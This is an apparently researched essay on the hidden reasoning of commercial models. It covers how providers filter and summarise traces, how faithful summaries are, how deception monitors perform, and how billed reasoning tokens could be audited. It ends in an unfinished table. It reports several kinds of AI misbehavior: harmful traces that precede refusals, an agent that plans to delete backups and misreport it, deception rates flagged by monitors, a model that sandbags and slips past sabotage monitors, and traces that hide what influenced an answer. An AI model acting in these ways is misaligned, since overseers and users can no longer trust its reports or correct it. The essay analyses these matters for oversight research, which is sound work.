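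OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage check for biological threats. A fast classifier first determines whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the text with a list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. OpenAI runs this check on all traffic to GPT-5's main reasoning model and its mini version. The check covers the user's messages, calls to external tools and the model's final output.

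That list doesn't mention summaries, though the check may cover them anyway. The omission matters because a summary can reach the reader while the model is still reasoning, so a check that ran only on the final answer would come too late to stop it.

Anthropic documents redaction, but AWS's *Thinking encryption* states that Claude 4 models don't produce redacted blocks. If AWS is right, some other safeguard has to catch any dangerous sentence in the opening lines of reasoning, which Claude 4 models show in detail.

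Google says its thought summaries are meant to make Gemini easier to debug, but that doesn't reveal whether Google also filters them. Grok 4 returns no readable reasoning, and neither do Anthropic's newer models by default, so the problem doesn't arise with them.

| Method | What the reader sees | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| The summarizer leaves the passage out | A summary that may have no mark where the passage was | OpenAI describes this; Anthropic claims that its summaries prevent misuse |
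| A classifier blocks the text | Nothing, or output that stops partway | OpenAI describes this for GPT-5's final output, but doesn't name summaries |
| The provider redacts the passage | An encrypted block in place of the text | Anthropic |

Redaction at least shows readers that something is missing, whereas a summarizer can remove the same passage and join the sentences on either side, leaving text that looks complete.

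### Harmful traces behind safe answers

Filtering the reasoning matters only if the reasoning contains harmful material that the answer leaves out. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When asked about getting around drug detection, Qwen3-8B wrote out detailed strategies in its reasoning, then refused in its answer.

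For each prompt, the benchmark's researchers collected a trace and an answer from each of four models. Two were Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B with their safety training intact. The other two were "abliterated" copies, modified to stop them from refusing. In the drug-detection example, the modified Qwen3-8B gave harmful instructions in both its trace and its answer. A test that graded only answers would have flagged this model but not the original.

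This example shows that a harmful trace can come before a safe answer, but not how often that happens, even in Qwen3-8B. Small open-weight models are also a poor guide to the rate in commercial ones. However, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that withheld traces from commercial models contained hazardous information even when the visible answer refused the request.

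### OpenAI's test of its summarizer

In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports testing the summarizer with its standard refusal evaluation, a set of prompts that ask for disallowed content such as hate speech or illicit advice. An automatic grader checked whether each output violated OpenAI's policies. The summarizer's `not_unsafe` score, the share of outputs without a violation, was 0.95 for both models, so the grader found a violation in about 5% of the summaries.

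OpenAI reports this result in one sentence, right after writing that o3 and o4-mini perform about as well as o1. The result looks worse when compared with the scores for the models' answers. Answers from o3 scored at least 0.98 in all 13 categories. Answers from o4-mini scored at least 0.96 in every category except extremist propaganda, where the model correctly refused 28 of 30 prompts. If each category counts equally, the averages are about 0.998 for o3 and 0.988 for o4-mini, so the summaries failed several times as often as the answers.

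These numbers also allow a rough estimate, which OpenAI doesn't make, of how often o3 produced a harmful trace but a safe answer. About 5% of the summaries were unsafe, but no more than about 2% of o3's answers were unsafe in any category. If OpenAI graded summaries and answers from the same responses, then in at least about 3% of them o3 gave a safe answer and the user would have seen an unsafe summary. The summarizer probably took the unsafe material from the trace. If so, at least that share of prompts produced a harmful trace and a safe answer. The real share could be much higher, because the summarizer had already removed some harmful material.

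The estimate depends on the grader, which may have flagged some harmless summaries. A summary that describes a hateful request in order to explain the refusal might look like a violation. OpenAI doesn't give the grader's error rate with this result.

The score also doesn't show how much harmful detail the summarizer removed, since that depends on how many traces were harmful to begin with. A 5% failure rate would mean that the summarizer removed nothing if 5% of the traces were harmful, but that it made seven out of every eight harmful traces safe if 40% were. OpenAI could have graded the traces too, but it didn't publish a figure for them in this part of the card.

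OpenAI doesn't break down its safety score for summaries by category, so a summary that repeats a slur counts the same as one that explains how to make a weapon. It scores answers in 13 categories, including violent illicit advice, but none is specifically for chemical or biological weapons, where a small amount of leaked detail could do the most damage.

The prompts were also fairly easy. On a more difficult set, the answers' scores fell to 0.92 for o3 and 0.90 for o4-mini. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. The card doesn't report summarizer scores for the harder prompts or the jailbreaks. Someone seeking dangerous information from a summary would be more likely to use a jailbreak than a plain request, so the 0.95 score may be too optimistic for such attempts.

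### Later system cards

By August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to drop the standard evaluation. According to the GPT-5 card, its recent models scored almost perfectly, so the test no longer showed whether a new model was safer. OpenAI had created a harder test from conversations that resemble real use, with many turns and several languages. The card's explanation of the two tests covers the models' outputs and doesn't mention the summarizer.

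OpenAI had a good reason to stop using the test on answers, but a summarizer that scored 0.95 could still improve. Reusing the old prompts could have shown whether GPT-5's summaries were any safer than o3's.

OpenAI was still using the harder test when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test measures whether the model's responses and actions are allowed, and OpenAI runs it without the safeguards used in its products. The system card reports that Astra is at least as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol across these evaluations. That result doesn't cover reasoning summaries, because a separate model writes them.

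Anthropic gives no figure in its developer guide to support the claim that summaries prevent misuse. A more informative test would grade the trace, the summary and the answer for every prompt. This would show how many harmful traces had safe summaries and how many unsafe summaries came with safe answers. Outsiders can't normally run this test on OpenAI's or Anthropic's commercial models, because the companies withhold the traces. Panfilov and colleagues recovered some traces through a security flaw, but the providers have since changed their systems.

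### Advice for developers who run gpt-oss

Developers who run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have the raw reasoning traces, so they have to decide what to show their users. OpenAI says they "should not show raw CoT to end users" and recommends a summary instead, for the reasons described earlier.

OpenAI also changed the format of its Responses API to support this advice. For gpt-oss, a reasoning item has a `summary` field for text the developer can display and a `content` field for the raw trace, which might be useful to researchers who study how models work. The software can return both at once, and the format does not prevent a developer from displaying the raw trace.

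The guide doesn't include a summarizer or a prompt for one. If a developer only asks another model to shorten the trace, that model could keep a dangerous passage because it seems important. The developer needs to tell the summarizer what to exclude, then check the results.

Anyone who runs gpt-oss can do this check properly by sending it a few hundred difficult prompts, saving each trace, summary and answer, and having a grader mark all three. If 30 traces contain harmful detail and three of their summaries repeat it, the summarizer removed the detail in 90% of those cases. This rate is more informative than the score OpenAI published for its own summarizer.

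### When the outline is enough

A summarizer can remove every exact instruction from a trace and still leave a useful outline. Suppose the assistant on a pottery studio's website has the recipe for the studio's secret red glaze, and a visitor asks for it. In its trace, the model goes through the studio's notes: add 0.5% copper carbonate and 1% tin oxide to a clear base, reduce the oxygen in the kiln from 900°C and fire to 1,280°C. The notes also record that iron came out brown. The model then decides not to share the recipe because the visitor isn't on the staff.

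The studio has told the summarizer to protect the recipe, so the visitor reads this:

> I looked at the studio's copper glaze, its low-oxygen firing, and why iron didn't work. I won't share the recipe because the visitor isn't a staff member.

The summary contains no quantities or temperatures. Suppose, though, that the visitor is a rival potter considering six coloring ingredients and two ways of firing, which makes 12 combinations. Getting the proportions and temperatures right takes ten test firings per combination, so testing all 12 could take 120 firings. Because the summary identifies the right combination, the rival needs only ten.

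How much the summary gives away depends on what the reader already knows. Another potter might know that copper can turn red in a kiln with little oxygen, and would need ten test firings with or without the summary. A beginner who has never used a kiln might not succeed even with the summary.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its rules for biology. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the model never to give detailed, actionable help with research that could also be used to make weapons. OpenAI treats general explanations and conceptual overviews as low risk because they wouldn't directly enable laboratory work. This is reasonable for beginners, but OpenAI also worries about experts who want to create or modify biological threats, and experts are better able to fill in the missing details. A summary could therefore follow the rules for overviews and still save an expert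 some work.

The pottery summary also includes the reason for the refusal, so the visitor can open a new chat, claim to be a new employee and ask again. When Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking visible, it warned that people might use the thinking to plan better jailbreaks. A filter that looks only for dangerous facts wouldn't remove the explanation. Removing it would make the next attempt harder, but an honest customer who was wrongly refused would have less idea why.

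### What the filter may hide from the user

A model can write about harm in its reasoning because the user asked for something dangerous or because the model plans to do something the user wouldn't want. A filter that removes both would protect the public from dangerous information, but it would also keep the user from being warned about the model's plan.

A summarizer that leaves out harmful content could hide the part of a trace that a user most needs to see. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent writes in its trace that it will delete the only backups and report that they were already missing. If the summarizer treats this as harmful content, the company might read only that the agent is "cleaning up old files".

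OpenAI's public descriptions don't establish whether its summarizer would remove the agent's plan. The refusal evaluation covers subjects such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, so a filter based on those categories might leave the plan in. But OpenAI published the o3 summarizer's score without a test of whether summaries preserve signs of misbehavior. That score would improve if the summarizer removed anything that sounded alarming, whether or not the user needed to know about it.

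OpenAI's own monitoring may catch some of what the user can't see. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used an automatic monitor to check for deception in the traces from a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. Some cases were minor, such as leaving out citations that the instructions required.

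OpenAI also checked the monitor on an internal set of examples. About 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it found about 84% of the deceptive ones. If the monitor were equally accurate on real conversations, it would flag 210 of every 10,000 GPT-5 responses. About 170 of those would be deceptive, and it would miss about 30 other deceptive responses. These numbers are rough because the internal examples may not resemble ordinary use.

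The monitor lets OpenAI find deception without showing anyone a dangerous trace, and it can check far more conversations than users would. OpenAI used the results to compare the two models and look for ways to improve them. That can make later responses more honest, but it doesn't help someone who has already received a deceptive response and has only a summary to judge it by. eWeek reports that users faced threats of bans after trying to make o1 reveal its full reasoning.

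Even the full trace may become less useful as a warning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. This makes it riskier to rely on OpenAI's monitor alone, but users who could read Astra's traces might not find much in them either.

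A provider could reduce the conflict by filtering more narrowly. In the backup example, the summarizer could leave out the commands for deleting the files but state that the agent planned to delete them and lie about it. It could also mark any place where it removed something, as a redacted block does, but an attacker who saw the mark would know that the trace contains something worth trying to extract.

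Providers could also warn users when their monitor flags a response. The company in the example would learn that the agent's report may be false, and the dangerous parts of the trace would stay hidden. At the accuracy OpenAI measured, about one warning in five would be a false alarm. Many users would probably accept that error rate before letting an agent delete their backups, but they might start to ignore warnings during ordinary conversations.

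## How faithful are summaries to the reasoning behind them?

Outsiders know little about how faithful reasoning summaries are, because normally only the provider has both the summary and the trace. The most direct comparison of the two covers 18 traces from one Claude model. Other studies suggest that a summary can hide doubts and false starts, and that even a perfect summary would still lack whatever the trace left out.

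### An answer the model remembered

Suppose someone planning to open a bike repair shop asks a model how many repairs a city of 200,000 people needs each year. The model writes this trace:

> I remember a figure of about 30,000 repairs a year for a city this size, though I'm not sure where it's from. I need to show how to get there. If half of the 200,000 residents own a bike, there are 100,000 bikes. If each one needs a repair every two years, that's 50,000 a year, which is too high. If 30% need one each year, that's 30,000, which works.

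The summarizer turns it into this:

> I started with the city's 200,000 residents and assumed that half own a bike. Based on typical repair rates, about 30% of those bikes need work each year, which gives roughly 30,000 repairs.

The model began with the answer and then looked for assumptions that would produce it. The summary contains the same arithmetic but presents it as how the model found the answer.

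If the shop owner has seen the figure of 30,000 in a trade magazine, she may take this as independent confirmation, though the model may have remembered the same article. She may also think the 30% rate comes from repair data, but the model chose it because it gave the right total, after its first guess had given 50,000.

If she knows that only 40% of residents own a bike, she might put that into the calculation and get 24,000. But the model had picked the 30% repair rate only to fit its guess about ownership, so the new figure isn't necessarily an improvement. If she had seen the trace, she would have known to look for a real repair rate first.

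### Four ways a summary can fail

A summary is unfaithful if it gives the reader a false idea of how the model reached its answer. Brevity alone doesn't make it unfaithful, since any summary has to leave out most of the trace. A summary can mislead by omitting a step, inventing one, changing the order of steps or tidying up a confused trace. Someone with both the trace and the summary could measure each of these.

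To find omissions, a tester lists the steps in the trace and checks which ones appear in the summary. The bike trace has six: the remembered figure, the doubt about its source, the guess about ownership, the result of 50,000, the decision that this was too high, and the 30% rate. The summary keeps only two, but a good summary might do the same, so the tester also needs to know which steps the answer depended on.

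With an open-weight model, the tester can change the trace and see whether the answer changes too. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports such an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, using questions for which the models included a particular item in more than 99% of their answers. After the researchers wrote a hint into the trace, the Qwen models included the item less than 15% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still included it in about 26% of cases with an extreme hint and 44% with a plausible one.

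Text in a trace can therefore affect the answer, and a summary that omits it can hide the cause. If someone deleted the remembered figure from the bike trace, the model might give its first result, 50,000, as the answer. That would show the summary had left out the most important step.

Inventions are easier to measure, because the tester can look in the trace for the source of each statement in the summary. In the bike summary, three of the four statements have a source (the population, the ownership guess and the 30% calculation). The fourth, "based on typical repair rates", has none, because the model never consulted or mentioned any repair rates.

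To measure changes of order, the tester takes the elements that both texts share and checks whether each pair appears in the same order in both. The trace introduces the figure of 30,000, then the ownership guess, then the 30% rate. The summary moves the 30,000 figure to the end, so two of the three pairs switch order. Kendall's tau is the number of unswitched pairs minus the number of switched pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for a complete reversal, and here it is −1/3.

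A summary can pass all these checks and still make the reasoning look more confident than it was. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a provider's summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent. They didn't test this. A tester could count the doubts and rejected attempts in the trace and see how many remain in the summary. A tester could also show the trace to one group of people and the summary to another, and ask both how likely the answer is to be right. If the people with the summary are consistently more confident, the summary has misled them.

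All these measures depend on people or models agreeing about what the steps are and which ones matter, and they often don't. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for the first false step in 237 solutions to hard physics problems. Physicists labeled 174 of the solutions, and two AI models that debated each other labeled all of them. For solutions with both labels, the physicists and the models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% expected by chance. Anyone publishing a single faithfulness score for summaries would need to show that a second judge gives a similar one.

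### Claude's hidden traces and their summaries

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that 9 of 18 hidden traces from Claude Opus 4.8 gave the answer before deriving it. A summary could conceal that order, but eight of the nine summaries preserved it. The ninth presented a check of the answer as its derivation, much like the bike summary. Elsewhere in the comparison, one summary stated a value as definite when the model had recalled it with some doubt, and another kept only remarks about formatting.

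This evidence is too weak to show whether concealment is common or rare. With one concealed case in nine, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 43%. That interval accounts only for chance, and the traces weren't a random sample of what customers ask. Anthropic also didn't supply the traces, and the researchers can't guarantee that their copies match the originals exactly.

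The result also doesn't show that Claude had memorized nine of the answers, because a model can do some calculation internally while it reads the question and then state the answer without writing out any steps. When a summary begins with the answer, the steps below it may be a justification for it rather than a record of how the model reached it, but the answer isn't necessarily a guess.

### The limit set by the trace

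If the bike model had left the figure it remembered out of its reasoning trace, even a perfect summary of that trace would have misled the shop owner just as badly.

Researchers can look for hidden starting points of this kind in open-weight models. Goodfire, a company that studies how language models work internally, examines "performative reasoning" in DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and some smaller models in its paper *Reasoning Theater*. In one method, the researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity as it writes. In another, they interrupt the model partway through its reasoning and force it to answer immediately. If the bike model answered 30,000 when someone stopped it after its first few words, the later arithmetic probably wasn't how it reached that answer. A customer with a summary can't apply either method, because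 the first requires access to the model's internals and the second requires control over its reasoning.

Other studies measure how often traces leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a remark that a professor favored option B. When a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged its influence from 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). According to Young, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning was mostly visible to customers.

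These rates limit what a summary can reveal. Suppose a model's traces acknowledge a hint 70% of the time, and the summarizer keeps 90% of those acknowledgments. The reader will learn about the hint in 63% of cases. Improving the summarizer could raise that to 70% at most.

A good summary of the reasoning could still tell the reader much more than the answer does. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most things.

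All of this evidence comes from exam questions with planted hints. Nobody knows whether a model that conceals a professor's suggestion on a chemistry question is equally likely to conceal its reasons for choosing one database over another. Planted hints are useful because the researcher knows what changed the answer, which is usually uncertain in ordinary use.

### How much the measure matters

The percentages also depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a trace has acknowledged a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then had three AI judges vote on the cases where it found nothing. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had been a reason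 for the answer or was only mentioned.

| Classifier | All cases | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B | Hints that appeal to the user's or an expert's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 74.4% | 91.6% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Phrase search and AI judges | 82.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 53.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first among the 12 models when faithfulness is measured with phrase search and AI judges, but seventh when it is measured with Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B, from the nonprofit research institute AI2, moves from ninth to third. Chen and colleagues had reported only 39% for DeepSeek-R1, although they used a different prompt and a different version of the model. Comparisons of faithfulness between companies' traces therefore mean little unless the same classifier judged both.

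Most of the disagreement is about what counts as an acknowledgment. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the phrase search and AI judges accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that it accepted. The 883 traces typically mentioned the opinion without treating it as a reason.

Anyone who measured the faithfulness of summaries would face the same choice of standard. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "I can't work this out, so I'll go with the professor's answer, B," and the summary reads "I noted the professor's view, compared the options and chose B." A phrase search would find the professor mentioned in both texts and count the summary as faithful. A stricter judge would reject it because it hides that the model gave up on the problem. The stricter standard is more useful to a customer who wants to know why the model chose B.

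### Summaries as evidence for monitors

OpenAI's published monitoring results come from language models that read reasoning traces, so they don't show how well a monitor would work with summaries.

Some researchers have decided that commercial summaries aren't worth evaluating. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of how OpenAI models handle cases from the European Court of Human Rights, graded only the models' final assessments and called a summary "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning. Across three versions of the prompt, the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the models had reasoned at length.

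In *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (2026), Algaba and colleagues measured how much summaries and traces each help a reader predict whether a model's answer is right. According to Yeadon and colleagues, the benefit depended substantially on the reader's strength and on whether the reader could see the question. They also point out that this kind of test has a weakness, because a reader who sees that a question is hard can predict a wrong answer without learning anything from the reasoning.

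Their own study avoids this by keeping each solution the same and changing what else the monitor sees. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics problems, writing out numbered steps. These solutions were written on request and were not hidden traces. Eight monitors then checked them for errors.

The researchers scored the monitors on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions they caught and the share of sound ones they passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 when given the full solution but not the correct answer, and 0.796 when given both.

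Most of that gain came from comparing conclusions rather than checking the argument. Knowing the correct answer helped the monitors catch solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence that it helped with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. When the researchers told the monitors that a solution's wrong conclusion was known to be correct, the share of these solutions that the monitors flagged fell by about 66 percentage points, even though the reasoning hadn't changed.

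If monitors rely this heavily on the conclusion, summaries probably make the problem worse. A summary usually keeps the conclusion and drops many of the intermediate steps, and when the answer happens to be right, an error can only be found in those steps. The study didn't include summaries, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The 24 solutions also show that hiding errors isn't always harmful. In eight, the error was in an attempt the model abandoned or corrected. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven more were calculation mistakes that didn't affect the answer. A summary that left these out would make the model look more careful than it was, but it wouldn't misrepresent the support for the answer.

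The other two had reached the right answer by luck. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player adds a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about amplitude instead of frequency. A summary that read "considered the effect of the mute and concluded that the value falls" would omit the only sign of the mistake.

A full trace doesn't guarantee a good judgment either. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to label an open-weight model's analyses of possible security flaws as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model they tested, the jury matched the human labels in 42% of 59 cases. Labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%.

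Across three models, the jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect". In one case, it unanimously accepted a claim that hidden characters in a text could cause a memory error, which human reviewers recognized as technically impossible. A human expert with the same material agreed with the original human labels much more often than the jury did, so the material contained enough information for a capable reader to judge the analyses.

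In another of the researchers' tests, a monitor did well at identifying when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Comparisons of summaries with traces should therefore include a monitor that is given only the answer. Otherwise, a summary might appear to work as well as a trace when neither was helping the monitor.

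### Summaries as evidence for people

Most customers read summaries themselves instead of passing them to a monitor. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reading summaries helps people decide when to believe a model. They recruited high school graduates, who knew some science but were unlikely to solve problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

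The researchers assigned 25 people to each kind of display. One group saw only the question and the answer. A second also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. A fourth saw arguments for and against the answer, written afterward by a different model. The table's last column can be calculated from the other two because half the answers were wrong.

| Participants saw | Judgments that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
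|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% |
| Summary | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% |

Neither the summary nor the trace helped people reject wrong answers, but the trace made them more likely to accept right ones. The researchers call traces "persuasive but not informative", which is harsher than these figures justify, since most of the extra answers people accepted were right. However, with only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, including the gap between the summary and the answer alone.

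Palod and colleagues also found that people rated traces and summaries as the least helpful displays for understanding how the model had reached its answer. Both seemed most useful to people already familiar with a problem. A customer who could check the answer anyway may therefore benefit more from a summary than one who has to rely on it.

In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test with help from a model. Some saw only the model's answer, some saw a summary of its reasoning next to the answer, and some had to go through the full trace before seeing the answer. People with summaries did no better than people with only the answer, but they trusted the model more and enjoyed using it more. With an open-weight model that wrote long traces, people who saw the full trace did worse than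 those who saw only the answer. In every group, people substantially overestimated how well they had done.

These results give providers a reasonable argument for showing summaries to the public, since a long trace can get in the way of the task. They also mean that user satisfaction is poor evidence of faithfulness, because a summarizer that left out all doubts might please users more than one that reported them. Neither study checked whether the summaries matched their traces.

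### What the providers have published

Anthropic says in its developer guide that summarization "preserves the key ideas of Claude's thinking process". The guide doesn't define a key idea or give any measurement, so a summary could meet this claim and still mislead. For the bike question, a summarizer could reasonably treat the population calculation as the key idea and the half-remembered figure as unimportant.

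OpenAI's published score for its summarizer measures only whether summaries follow its content rules, so a summary could pass even if every step in it were made up. Google's description of what its summaries are meant to do doesn't show whether they do it.

The companies could test how faithful their summaries are without giving rivals anything useful. Each company has both the summaries and the full reasoning, so it could run its models on public exam questions, compare the two and publish only the scores. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's grading.

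OpenAI could remove most of that difficulty by running its commercial summarizer on traces from its open-weight gpt-oss models and publishing both the traces and the summaries for anyone to compare. The traces of its commercial models may be longer or harder to follow, so the results might not carry over exactly. But if the summarizer often omitted or invented reasoning on gpt-oss, that would be a good reason to doubt its summaries of the commercial models' traces.

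## Can customers check the hidden reasoning they pay for?

Customers can't check the number of reasoning tokens on their bills. The provider counts the tokens, reports the total and hides the text. Researchers have proposed ways to audit the count, but these depend on the provider's cooperation, and a dishonest provider could pass several of them with a false count.

### What customers pay for

Customers pay the output price for the full trace, not the summary, and the trace often makes up most of the bill. When Anthropic returns an empty thinking field, they save time but no money. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record for o4-mini's response to a problem about a ship's speed. It lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning and 326 were the answer. OpenAI includes reasoning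 in the output total, while Google lists it separately and charges for the sum. In Google's logic puzzle about the three houses, the customer pays for 468 tokens, of which only 171 are listed as output.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues note in *Token Inflation* (2026) that frontier reasoning models cost tens of dollars per million tokens. Suppose a model costs $20 per million output tokens and writes a hidden 3,000-token trace and a 300-token answer. The customer sees the answer and a 500-token summary of the trace. Those 800 visible tokens would cost 1.6 cents, but the customer pays 6.6 cents because the bill covers the full trace and the answer. The table shows what happens if the provider overstates the trace by 20%.

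| | Reasoning tokens billed | Answer tokens billed | One request | One million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate count | 3,000 | 300 | $0.066 | $66,000 |
| 20% overcount | 3,600 | 300 | $0.078 | $78,000 |

If a provider charged $20 per million tokens and billed 3,600 reasoning tokens per request when the model had used only 3,000, the customer would lose $12,000 over a million requests. No single response would look odd, because a 3,600-token trace is as believable as a 3,000-token one.

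Customers can limit the cost of an overcount with the `max_tokens` setting, which on Claude caps the reasoning and the answer together. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the output in this example would cost at most 8 cents per request. The cap wouldn't reveal an overcount, though, and setting it too low can cut off the answer.

### Clues in the response

A customer can count the tokens in a visible answer but not in a hidden trace, because they can't see its text. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the model may write a longer or shorter trace each time.

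Response time gives a rough clue to the length of the hidden reasoning. If a model writes 100 tokens per second, a trace of 3,000 tokens takes 30 seconds and one of 3,600 takes 36, but a busy server could also add six seconds. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured delays at services that resell access to many companies' models. They warn that server load, routing, model processing and the network all affect the delay, so it's hard to attribute a change to any one of them.

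The encrypted block also gets longer as the trace does, so a customer could compare its size with the reported token count over many requests. Blocks that are unusually small for their counts would suggest that the provider inflated those counts. This wouldn't reveal a provider that added 20% to every count, because the ratio of block size to count would be consistent across requests and the customer doesn't know what it should be. The provider could also pad the blocks, since it creates them. None of the audit schemes described below uses block size as evidence.

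These clues might expose a careless overcount, such as a bill for 50,000 reasoning tokens on a response that took two seconds, but they are too imprecise to reveal the 20% overcount in the example.

### Committing to the trace: CoIn

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed an audit in which a trusted third party checks the hidden tokens without reading the whole trace:

1. The provider splits the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. Using a model that the auditor picks, it turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
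2. The provider puts the embeddings through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that changes if the input does. It combines the codes in pairs, again and again, until one code is left, and gives that code to the auditor.
3. A customer who doubts the bill asks for an audit of some of the blocks, 30% by default. The provider reveals the embeddings of about a tenth of the tokens in each one, with the codes needed to recalculate the final code. If the result doesn't match, the provider has changed something since it committed to the trace.
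4. Two small neural networks judge whether the tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This is meant to catch a provider that pads the trace with junk.
5. If the scores are too low, the auditor examines more blocks. If the trace still hasn't passed when the blocks run out, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the original reasoning.

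CoIn detected up to 94.7% of padded traces when the provider added three fake tokens for every genuine one. When 10% of the tokens were fake, it had a 40.1% chance of detecting them. The 20% overcount in the example is much closer to the second case. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less reason to cheat by such small amounts, but the example shows that they add up for large customers.

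CoIn can also wrongly flag an honest provider. The network that compares blocks with the answer correctly classified 87.9% of genuine blocks. Some real reasoning has little to do with the final answer, for instance when the model tries an approach and abandons it.

To use CoIn, a provider would have to process every trace in this way and respond to audits. On average, an audit of an honest response exposes less than 40% of the block embeddings and less than 4% of the tokens. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the reasoning from this material, they recovered much of its meaning but not its wording. A company that hides traces to prevent distillation might not accept even this partial exposure.

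### Predicting the length: PALACE

Wang and colleagues' method, PALACE, uses the prompt and the answer to estimate how long the trace should have been. The provider first releases a sample of prompts, full traces and answers from its own model. The auditor uses the sample to train small language models, with versions for different subjects, to predict trace length. The customer then submits a prompt and its answer, a classifier picks the right version, and the auditor compares the prediction with the count on the bill.

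Wang and colleagues counted a PALACE prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length, and a 20% overcount on one request would fall within that margin. With auditors built on Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models, 58–64% of predictions were correct for math, coding and medicine, and 87–88% for general questions.

PALACE is more useful for large batches, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. The same auditors' predicted totals were off by about 5–8% for general questions, math and coding, and 14–17% for medicine, if the paper's error figures are percentages, as they appear to be. A 20% overcount across thousands of coding requests might stand out, but one on medical questions would be hard to tell from the auditor's own error. The tests used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs, so they don't show how well PALACE would work on OpenAI's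 or Anthropic's models.

For PALACE to work, the provider would have to publish some genuine reasoning traces, and outsiders would need a way to verify that they came from its model. Once the auditor has these traces, PALACE, unlike CoIn, needs nothing more from the provider.

### Counting a visible trace

Publishing the reasoning trace wouldn't let customers verify the token count either, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "unhappy" as one token, but a provider could report it as "un" and "happy" and charge for two.

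*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this kind of misreporting. A trusted auditor with access to the model estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for each text, then checks whether the provider's reported counts are too high over a series of requests. The auditor needed about 70 queries to flag a dishonest provider reliably. According to Hoque and colleagues, the test needs the full reasoning text, so it wouldn't work with the summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return.

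### How a false count could pass

Hoque and colleagues acted as a dishonest provider and got inflated counts past all three audits. They could do this because the provider supplies or influences the evidence the auditor examines.

| Audit | Weakness | Average inflation that the audit missed |
|---|---|---|
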